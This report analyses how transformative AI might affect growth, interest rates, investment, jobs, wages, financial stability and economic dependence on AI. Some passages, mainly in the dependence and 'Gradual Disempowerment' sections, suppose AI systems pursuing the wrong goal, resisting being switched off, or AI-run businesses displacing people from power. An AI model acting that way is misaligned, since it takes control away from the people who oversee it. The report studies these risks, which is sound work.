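Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Karnofsky, who introduced the term transformative AI, backs either growth or catastrophe. He wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise pays $1,000. The odds imply a probability of about 17% that he wins. Output would quadruple in 20 years if it grew 7.2% a year, so Karnofsky could win without explosive growth.

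### What interest rates imply

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders then have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to look for signs that investors expect a boom. In its simplest form,

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is growth in consumption per person, ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and σ measures how willing they are to let their spending vary over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

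People who expected human extinction would see little point in saving, which would also raise interest rates. High rates could therefore mean that people expect either rapid growth or extinction, while low rates would be evidence against both.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates, using inflation-protected bonds and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates, so a single country's rate is an imprecise guide to the growth expected there.

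In May 2026, 30-year US government bonds paid 2.7% a year above inflation. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, this implies that consumption per person will grow 1.7% a year over 30 years. With the weaker link between growth and interest rates that the researchers found in the data, it implies about 3.2%. Investors do not see decades of 10 or 30% growth as the most likely outcome.

Interest rates are much less useful for ruling out a smaller chance of a boom. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of a boom so large that it would make extra savings worthless to them. Savings then help them in only 80% of cases, so a 30-year bond has to pay 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much in total. This adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly rate over 30 years. A 50% chance would add 2.3 points.

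The 2.7% rate is therefore consistent with the bet's 20% odds if investors otherwise expect growth of about 1% a year. It is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance unless investors otherwise expect incomes to stagnate or fall, or care very little about when they spend their money.

Growth might also not raise interest rates. If people mainly care how their income compares with their neighbours', growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. New products could keep extra money valuable even in a much richer world. Either possibility would weaken the argument about bets for the same reason.

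Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. A boom could raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today. Also, the company that develops the most important AI may be private, or a government may take over its technology.

### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become for investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to break even. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Their own forecasts and analysts' estimates put the total at about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

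They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. If the 2022 investment only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies then owned 155/0.25, or $620 billion, of it. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. Total investment for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which has to replace old equipment as well as expand the stock. This gives

rise in AI productivity = (2,452/620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.7 times

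The AI sector produced only about 3% of US output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive raises GDP by about 5%. Larger gains require further breakthroughs. In the model, up to two more can occur, one in 2029 and one in 2030, and each multiplies the sector's productivity by another factor of 2.7.

| Further breakthroughs | Assumed probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | Average addition to growth, 2024–2030 (points a year) | AI's share of output |
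|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.6 | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 6.8 | 39% |

With two breakthroughs, US growth would average roughly 9% a year, including growth from other sources. Wachter and Wachter gave each breakthrough a 50% chance because that represents the greatest uncertainty, not because they derived it from the investment figures. The spending supports only the 5% gain, and only if the companies have judged their investments well.

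AI companies may be overinvesting, as companies did in fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each of the five may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, though at most one can. In either case, their total spending would overstate how productive AI is likely to become.

For the longer run, Wachter and Wachter estimate growth of about 7% a year from share prices. They add a normal risk premium of 5% to the 2.7% bond rate, which gives a required return of about 8%. Dividends provide only about 1%, so the other 7% must come from growth. With a premium of 3%, the same calculation gives less than 5%. The calculation also leaves out the cash companies return through share buybacks, and including it would lower the estimate further.

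In their model, high expected growth raises the real interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because nobody knows whether the breakthroughs will come and cautious investors still want safe savings in case they don't. Heavy AI investment is therefore compatible with moderate interest rates.

### Growth rates, dates and probabilities compared

The forecasts in the table measure different things. The survey asked about five-year averages, while two of the bets could be decided by one exceptional year. One year of 15% growth and four years of 2% would average 4.5%. The August 2026 bet also ends in 2033, between the survey's two periods, so a boom in the early 2030s could fall outside both periods.

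| Forecast, bet or inference | Growth | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists surveyed | US GDP, 2.5% a year | 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 | Median forecast |
| AI experts surveyed | US GDP, 3.0% a year | 2045–2049 | Median forecast |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | US GDP, 3.5% a year (80% range 1.0–7.0) | 2045–2049 | Median forecast; 14% chance of rapid progress |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | US GDP, 5.3% a year (80% range 2.3–9.3) | 2045–2049 | Median forecast |
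| Elon Musk | Economy doubles, 12–15% a year | By 2031 or 2032 | "Probably" |
| August 2026 bet | US output per person, at least 15% in one year | By the end of 2033 | 20%, or 33% if money is worth half as much in a boom |
| Barnett's bet | World output, more than 30% in one year | Before 2043 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's bet | World output quadruples (7.2% a year) or halves | By the end of 2044 | 17% |
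| 30-year interest rate | US consumption per person, about 1.7–3.2% a year | 2026–2056 | None; an average over possible outcomes |
| AI investment, no further breakthroughs | AI adds 0.8 points a year to US growth | 2024–2030 | 25% (assumed) |
| AI investment, two further breakthroughs | AI adds 6.8 points a year to US growth | 2024–2030 | 25% (assumed) |

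## Job losses and falling pay can come without a growth boom

Economic disruption is the loss of jobs, income or firms faster than people and institutions can adjust. Whether AI causes it depends on how quickly AI takes over work and how quickly people find other work, and the growth rate doesn't reliably indicate either. During the Industrial Revolution, British wages barely rose for sixty years while output grew. Companies can also replace workers with software that saves them very little money, which would cut jobs without adding much to growth. In the United States and France, employers have already cut back on hiring young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, although AI has had little visible effect on growth.

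### Displacement and adjustment

A rough formula combines the two speeds:

extra unemployment = share of workers displaced each year × years they take to find new work

An American job search normally takes about three months. If AI displaced 2% of workers a year and they found new jobs that quickly, unemployment would rise by only 0.5 percentage points. The median American in the survey by Korinek and colleagues expects someone displaced by AI to need about eight months, which would raise unemployment by 1.3 points. If the search took two years, the increase would be 4 points.

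Fast growth can come with little disruption if other employers are hiring. In West Germany, farming's share of employment fell from about a quarter in 1950 to less than a tenth in 1973. Output per hour grew by more than 4.7% a year, yet unemployment fell from about 11% to about 1%, because factories and offices hired the people who left farming. Growth and disruption can also both be small, as in Anthropic's modest scenario.

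### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described the poverty of English factory workers during an industrial boom. The economic historian Robert Allen named the preceding decades of stagnant wages after him in *Engels' Pause* (2009). By Allen's figures, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

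Allen's explanation is that new machines made capital more valuable while savings were scarce. The rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and wages rose once there was enough capital for each worker. In Anthropic's scenarios, a similar shortage lowers wages when companies cannot easily build more data centres and other capital.

Historians dispute both the wage figures and the explanation. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Allen relied on a later index by Charles Feinstein, which shows much smaller gains. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts accepts that workers' purchasing power grew slowly but finds that their share of national income changed little.

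These two findings are compatible because workers spent most of their pay on things they did not make. If a weaver's pay rises as fast as the value of her cloth, her share of that value stays the same. But if bread becomes more expensive compared with cloth, her pay buys less bread. Crafts blames slow wage growth mostly on slow productivity growth, which would make the period a poor precedent for machines taking income from workers. It would still show that an industrial revolution can do little for most workers' living standards for two generations.

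Output per worker grew by only about 0.6% a year during the pause. If AI raised that growth to 4.7% a year, the same 46% rise would take about eight years. The delay before wages catch up might not shrink as much, because it depends on how quickly investors build capital and workers change occupation.

### Automation that saves very little

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) why automation can hurt workers without bringing much growth. Automation reduces demand for workers in the tasks it takes over, but it also lowers costs, which leaves customers with more to spend on other things and so creates jobs elsewhere. New tasks for people can also add jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so technologies" when they are just good enough to replace people but save too little to create many jobs. Self-service checkouts and automated telephone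 lines are typical examples.

Suppose a call centre employs 100 people at $40,000 a year each and replaces them with software that costs $39,000 a year per job. The company saves $100,000 a year, and the workers lose jobs that paid $4 million a year in total. If the software's price reflects what it costs to provide, and the workers find equally productive jobs at once, the economy gains only the $100,000 a year. If they each spend three months out of work, the economy loses about $1 million of output, which equals ten years of the company's savings.

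Software that cost $4,000 per job would save $3.6 million a year. The same 100 people would lose their jobs, but customers and owners would have far more to spend on other work. For a given number of lost jobs, mediocre AI can therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI. But better AI would probably also replace more people, so progress in AI does not necessarily make workers safer.

In the equations of Korinek and colleagues, too, the number of people who have to leave office work depends mainly on how many tasks AI takes over and how many new tasks appear, while the productivity gain depends heavily on how much better AI does each task. But AI may not stay mediocre for long, because the cost of a given level of performance is falling fast.

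### Why normal staff turnover might not be enough

Companies can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030, even though not replacing leavers seems almost enough to account for the fall in employment. Employment in cognitive occupations falls by 21.5% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, or about 7% a year. In normal times, 0.63% of these workers quit and look for another job each month, or about 7.6% a year.

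One reason is that the decline is uneven. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. If cognitive employment fell by only 2% before 2028, for example, it would have to fall by 10.5% a year over the next two years to end up 21.5% lower, which is well above normal turnover.

People also quit less when jobs are hard to find, which is when employers need more people to leave. In the model, 55% of normal quits depend on job prospects. If the chance of finding a job halved, quits would fall from 0.63% a month to 0.46%, which is about 5.5% a year.

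A larger problem is that people who leave office jobs usually take other office jobs. Only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find work move into a different kind of occupation. When employers stop replacing staff who leave, the jobs that the other 81% would have taken disappear. This protects current staff from dismissal but leaves fewer openings for new graduates and people who have already quit.

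Many of these people would have to become nurses, electricians or drivers, and the scenario assumes that such moves become much harder than they are now. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, about two-thirds of the lost cognitive jobs correspond to someone still unemployed at the start of 2030. Retraining or faster hiring elsewhere could reduce that share even if AI advanced just as quickly.

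### Fewer jobs for young workers

AI had not caused widespread job losses by late 2026. US unemployment was 4.2% in June, a level the central bank associates with full employment, according to Fortune (2026). In March, Fortune (2026) reported on an Anthropic study that could have detected a rise in unemployment from 3% to 6% in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, but found none.

The clearest changes are in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed group of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. It ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could help with, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

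Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. Because young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, the shortfall equals about 1% of all jobs in it.

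Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or rose where AI mainly helps workers. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is partly responsible, since higher interest rates or a general shortage of graduate jobs would not obviously produce it.

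Brynjolfsson and his co-authors nevertheless present their results as descriptive. When they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18% to 9%. Graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be especially good at what people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

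The timing is also ambiguous. Compared with employment in the occupations least exposed to AI, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose early in the pandemic, then fell by about 30 percentage points from its 2020 peak. About 13 of those points only reversed the earlier rise. A general slowdown in hiring probably explains part of the decline. Both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022 across all age groups and levels of exposure to AI, and low hiring is hardest on people who don't yet have a job.

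The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the national change. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13% in that sample but only 2% in a large Census Bureau survey, and the 2% was not clearly different from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services.

### Evidence from France

France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, compared occupations by how easily AI could do or assist with their tasks. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

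Fewer contracts have ended too, so the total number of employees has not visibly fallen despite lower hiring. Firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as would be expected from other firms' experience. This is reassuring but not decisive, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and their growth would hide some of the job losses it causes.

French hiring seems to have changed before most firms benefited much from AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of the firms using it had seen productivity gains.

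DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because little time has passed and companies still make only modest use of AI.

### Missing office jobs and slower pay growth

The largest estimate of lost jobs covers white-collar workers of all ages. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. The report finds that if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued, the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than it does.

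White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That leaves white-collar employment 1.5 million below its earlier trend, but more than half of this shortfall is growth that didn't happen, so its size depends on whether the trend would have continued. Comparing employment with its trend also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates or of companies reversing their heavy hiring during the pandemic. Job postings are more suggestive of AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, but it hardly changed across the wider economy.

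The balance of jobs gained and lost looks more favourable. The Economist estimated that AI had created about a million US jobs since mid-2023 and caused about 200,000 layoffs, according to SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026). But a count of layoffs misses people companies never hired. Unemployment figures can miss them too, because some take worse jobs. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (Gioino, 2026) reports that many graduates in fields exposed to AI have taken jobs in shops and restaurants.

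Evidence on pay is mixed. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wage growth declined by 6.7% in occupations that used AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

Edlich and Slok's result is almost the reverse of the payroll study's, which found a large change in young people's employment and little change in base pay. The payroll data exclude bonuses and overtime, so they could miss some losses in pay. Edlich and Slok's average for each occupation could hide a fall in jobs for the young. Their largest effect, a 24.3% decline for service workers, seems surprisingly big for AI to have caused within about two years.

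### Could layoffs cause a collapse in demand?

In early 2026 an essay by the investment research firm Citrini Research popularised a scenario in which AI causes a deep recession by replacing office workers. In this scenario, companies lay off staff, who then spend less. Other companies lose sales and use AI to cut costs, which leads to more layoffs. Fortune reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, has described severe white-collar job losses as one of three possible outcomes.

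Suppose AI takes over work that earns 4% of national income, and all that pay goes to the owners of AI. At the spending rates used earlier (95% of income for workers and 50% for owners), consumer spending falls by 1.8% of national income. If each dollar of lost sales eventually reduces output by $1.50, output falls by 2.7%. An economy growing 2% a year would shrink if the whole fall came within a year, while one growing 10% would still expand. Weak demand is therefore most likely to cause a recession when AI replaces many workers without raising productivity much.

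Companies could also support demand with the money they save. They might cut prices, leaving customers more to spend, or invest in new buildings and equipment. Workers as a whole would not necessarily earn less either. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower than without AI, but other workers gain nearly as much as those workers lose. However, the model leaves out slumps in demand, which could prevent those gains.

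Governments and central banks can also respond. In the example, unemployment benefits that replaced half of the lost pay would remove the whole shortfall in spending if the government borrowed the money. But benefits usually run out, and people who have never had a job often don't qualify. Lower interest rates encourage spending and investment, though some of that investment might go into automation.

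Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. These jobs would maintain spending and give workers more bargaining power, which payments alone might not do. But the revenue would be much smaller if AI replaced workers without making the economy much more productive.

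## What economic dependence on AI means

A society depends economically on AI when withdrawing or restricting it would do more harm than the society is willing or able to bear. Growth and financial markets could come to rely on AI investment, companies and public services could become unable to operate without AI, or governments could get most of their revenue from AI instead of workers. Any of these could happen without the others, and none requires fast growth. In late 2026, only the reliance on investment was clearly large.

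| Who depends on AI | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Growth and financial markets | AI investment's contribution to growth; AI companies' share of all borrowing; what banks and investors stand to lose |
| Companies and public services | Output lost after a day, a month and a year without AI; time needed to do the work some other way |
| Governments | Share of tax revenue from AI and other capital, compared with the share from wages and workers' spending |

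### Reliance on AI investment

AI investment already adds to US growth. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, says it is also helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected. He warns in EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) that this investment could threaten financial stability if returns disappoint or the public loses trust in AI.

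Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England's November 2026 report estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts this at about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Together with chipmakers and data centre operators, these companies are borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects them to need even more in 2027 and thinks their borrowing may already be raising interest rates for other borrowers.

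The cloud companies' potential exposure is slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This is not a forecast of losses, since a guarantee costs nothing unless someone else fails to pay. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion in exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, private lenders and electricity companies involved in financing AI. Some loans may appear in both totals, so adding the totals could count them twice.

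If the five largest investors cut their planned 2026 spending back to the 2025 level, they would spend about $374 billion less, a little over 1% of US GDP. This is only a rough guide to the effect on growth, because lower imports would offset part of the fall, while losses on shares and loans could make it worse.

Markets can depend on AI investment even if AI does little useful work, and a crash is most likely if AI falls short of expectations. A crash would hurt the economy, but it would not prevent people from switching AI off. The greater danger to human control over AI is that governments might avoid restricting it for fear of causing a crash.

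### Work that cannot continue without AI

How much an economy uses AI is a poor guide to how badly it would cope without AI. Suppose two economies both grow by 3% a year and use AI for 30 of 100 equally important tasks. One still trains people in those tasks, maintains its older software and practises working without AI. If AI stopped, this economy could still do half the usual amount of each of the 30 tasks. The other has let these skills disappear and could do only 5%.

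With the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 used earlier, output would fall by 23% in the prepared economy (1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 2) = 0.77) and by 85% in the unprepared one (1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 20) = 0.15). The difference would not show up in growth and usage statistics until AI stopped.

Suppose staying prepared costs 1% of output every year. The economy would be slightly smaller but would grow at the same rate. If AI stopped for three months, preparation would save about 15.5% of a year's output, so it would pay for itself if such interruptions happened at least once every 15 years.

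A single company might still decide not to prepare for an interruption, because it would bear the whole cost of preparing while its customers would bear much of the loss. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that competition will push companies to hand more decisions to AI. It also predicts that people will stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over, which could remove the alternatives to AI before it is fully ready.

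Preparation also makes it easier to correct AI. In the prepared economy, engineers could switch off a faulty system while they repaired it, but in the unprepared one, people might have to keep using a system they knew was harmful. Being able to switch a system off matters more for AI than for electricity, which every rich country also depends on, because an AI system might pursue the wrong goal.

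Using several AI suppliers reduces dependence on any one company, but not on AI itself. If three suppliers each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three are down together for about half a minute a year. If all three use the same cloud provider, and it fails 0.1% of the time, customers lose all three for almost nine hours a year. The Bank of England wants the financial system to avoid relying too heavily on one cloud provider, according to *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

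The most direct way to measure this kind of dependence is to switch AI off in one part of an organisation and record what happens. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Workers still use AI for so few tasks that most of the economy could probably manage without it. AI companies, which use it to write much of their code, depend on it much more.

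### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Governments could also come to need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society in this way without any AI system trying to seize power. Their premise is that economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people today, but that nothing guarantees this.

People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and most of it comes from people who earn their money by working. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter even more than voting, but that people overlook it because every society so far has needed its people.

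History partly supports this premise. States provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues consider this need a substantial cause of South Korea's and Taiwan's moves to democracy. But being needed helps people only if they can refuse to cooperate. Slave owners also depended on the work of people who had almost no power.

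The next premise is that AI would weaken both sources of influence. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work. A government with automated police and soldiers could put down protests without worrying that its forces might refuse orders.

The vote and the law might protect people even if they had no economic leverage. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote and receive large amounts of public money, and the law protects children and people who are too ill to work. However, these groups live in societies that still need most adults to work, and human judges, officials and police enforce their rights, so their example does not show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. It suggests that keeping people in charge of courts and armed forces may matter more than keeping them in office jobs.

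Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI would pursue harmful incentives more effectively. A company that profits from addictive entertainment, for example, could use AI to make it more addictive. But regulators and campaigners could use AI too, and the paper proposes AI delegates to argue for people's interests. The balance would depend largely on who could afford the most capable systems.

Another premise is that loss of influence in one part of society spreads to others. The paper's example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Governments eventually restricted smoking, so politics can also correct the economy, though in this case it did so slowly.

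Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to influence their future. In the milder version, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy produces or the government does. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, and humanity may die out.

The extreme version is harder to defend. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people's share of it fell from 100% to 5%, they would still have five times as much as before. That would protect them only if they could still buy enough food, land and energy, and the law still protected their property.

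The argument also requires AI to keep advancing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. A recession or political backlash could interrupt that progress, although Kulveit and colleagues would expect a backlash to become less effective as people lost influence.

### The comparison with oil states

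*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy to economies that depend on oil. These often do less to raise ordinary people's living standards than more varied economies do. Oil revenue can fund the government without a productive population, so the government has less reason to invest in its people. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies less reason to invest in people too, but with much more at stake.

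Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and later collects $300,000 in extra taxes as a result. If AI reduced those extra taxes to $50,000, the spending would no longer pay for itself. The government might still provide schools because voters wanted them, but it would lose one of its own reasons for doing so.

Oil states show that a government can keep people comfortable while giving them little power. Saudi Arabia and Qatar provide generous benefits and charge their citizens no income tax on wages, but give them little say in who governs. Norway, Canada and Australia also export large amounts of oil, gas or minerals, yet remain democracies. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found its first large oil field in 1969, which suggests it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives. Most rich countries already have such institutions.

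Norway is only a limited test, because it still needs workers and taxes their wages, and because oil cannot replace soldiers or civil servants as AI might. A democracy that needed almost nobody's work would be unprecedented.

On their website, *intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine propose bringing institutions closer to ordinary people as AI becomes more powerful. Some jobs may take longer to automate because they rely on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. Drago discusses this obstacle in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

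### Restrepo's model of a shrinking labour share

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) shows how workers' share of income could fall towards zero. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

He distinguishes work that growth cannot do without, such as producing energy, from work that is valuable but not essential to growth, such as crafts. AI eventually does at least part of all the essential work, though people may keep some of the rest. In the simplest case, where all work is essential,

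output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all its workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. Workers earn A × H out of a total income of A × (Q + H), so their share is H ÷ (Q + H). If Q and H are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q rises to 900, their share falls to 10%. Their pay stays the same, and all the extra income goes to the owners of the computers.

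Restrepo also shows that total wages would not fall below their level before such AI existed. Workers could in principle form a separate economy without AI and produce as much as they used to, so in a competitive market they would earn at least that much by staying in the economy with AI. But an individual worker's pay drops at once if computing power is plentiful and better algorithms suddenly allow AI to do the last of that worker's tasks.

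The guarantee for total wages fails if land or energy is scarce, because the separate economy would have to compete with AI for them. Such competition makes people poor in the extreme version of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

A labour share near zero could be a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these estimates, all the world's computers would equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching 3.5 billion workers would take 35,000 to 3.5 million times as much computing power, which would take 15 to 22 years to reach if capacity doubled every year. The comparison is crude, because an AI worker might need more or less computation than a brain.

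Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, welcome Restrepo's economic definition of AI that can do all work, because it makes rigorous debate possible. The assumption that enough computing power can substitute for a human being is open to debate. Restrepo asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI were always available and as good as a team of the world's best therapists. If some would, and people always spent a fifth of national income on services that only humans could provide, labour's share of income could not fall below 20%.

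### Spreading ownership

If everyone owned part of the capital, people could keep their incomes even if wages became unimportant. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes treating AI as a commons, a resource that people govern together.

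Kulveit and colleagues object that payments from the state would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Shares held in people's own names would be harder to take away than an annual payment, though people would still rely on the government to enforce their ownership.

Owners can also lose influence when new industries grow faster than their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. If someone's savings grew by 4% a year while the economy grew by 15%, their share of the economy would fall by 78% in 15 years. A fund that kept buying into new AI companies would protect people better than one that held only older firms.

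Spreading ownership within one country does not help people elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues warn that a few companies in rich countries capture most of the value from AI. A country that imports its AI could lose revenue from taxes on wages without gaining any AI profits to tax or share.

### Dependence at ordinary growth rates

In Restrepo's simplest equation, the labour share falls whenever computing power grows, however slowly. The table starts from an economy in which AI can already do all work but workers still receive 60% of income, and it assumes the rest comes from computing power.

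| Growth of computing power (% a year) | Output growth at the start (% a year) | Output growth when the labour share reaches 10% (% a year) | Years until the labour share is 45% | Years until it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 20 | 88 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 27 |
| 30 | 12 | 27 | 2 | 10 |

Workers' share of income could therefore fall from most of the total to very little within a long lifetime, even if growth never reaches 3%. Slow growth gives people more time to respond, but it does not prevent the change. Companies and public services could lose their alternatives to AI much sooner, as in the example of the two economies growing at 3%.

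### What a labour share of 45% would show

If the US labour share fell from 60% to 45%, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, much more income would go to the owners of capital. Workers would not necessarily be poorer, since total pay hardly changes in that scenario. The labour share also doesn't measure who owns the capital, and if most households owned shares in AI companies through their pensions, the fall would matter less to them. The labour share can also fall for reasons other than AI, such as monopoly profits or high oil prices.

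The government would also still rely on workers if the labour share were 45%. Suppose it taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 20%. Wages would provide 69% of the revenue from these taxes at a labour share of 60%, and 55% at a labour share of 45%. They would provide less than half only if the labour share fell below 40%.

The labour share is an even weaker guide to whether companies could operate without AI. If AI became very cheap, companies could use it for almost everything while still spending most of their money on staff. Only a small share of US business income goes to computing equipment today, yet few companies could operate without computers.

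## When concern should begin

When to start dealing with a problem depends on how long the response takes as well as on when the harm would arrive:

latest start = date of harm − lead time

The lead time is the time needed to notice a problem, agree on a response and put it in place. If those steps take six months, 18 months and a year, a government that wants to be ready by January 2030 has to start by January 2027, when growth may still look normal.

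### Starting before the scenarios separate

Anthropic's three scenarios for the US economy coincide in mid-2026, and Korinek and colleagues find that they diverge almost entirely after 2027. By the start of 2030, 2.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed in the modest scenario and 17.9% in the extreme one.

The table shows how much the scenarios would differ on the last date for starting a response. Its final three columns give the share of all tasks done with AI, calculated from the S-shaped curves that Korinek and colleagues use to connect mid-2026 with 2030.

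| Lead time | Latest start | Modest (%) | Substantial (%) | Extreme (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | January 2029 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| 2 years | January 2028 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 years | January 2027 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 years | Mid-2026 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With a lead time of three years, the government would have to start when AI did between 1.6% and 2.6% of tasks. Nobody can measure AI use that precisely. The 1.4% estimate for mid-2026, for example, would be 2.5% if Korinek and colleagues had not allowed for firms that use AI for only some of their work.

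Productivity figures would be more useful by early 2028. The simple formula for gains in total factor productivity (TFP) implies that during 2027 AI would add about 1.9 percentage points to TFP growth in the extreme scenario, 0.5 in the substantial one and 0.1 in the modest one. Extreme change would probably stand out, but the difference between substantial and modest change would be only slightly larger than the 0.3-point revision that US statisticians made to yearly productivity growth in late 2026.

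If the government waited for those figures and then needed three years to prepare, it would be ready in early 2031, a year after cognitive unemployment had reached 17.9%. If it needed only 18 months, it would be ready in mid-2029. The case for starting now therefore depends on how quickly the government can prepare, as well as on how quickly AI develops. January 2030 is also a late deadline, because unemployment would start rising before then.

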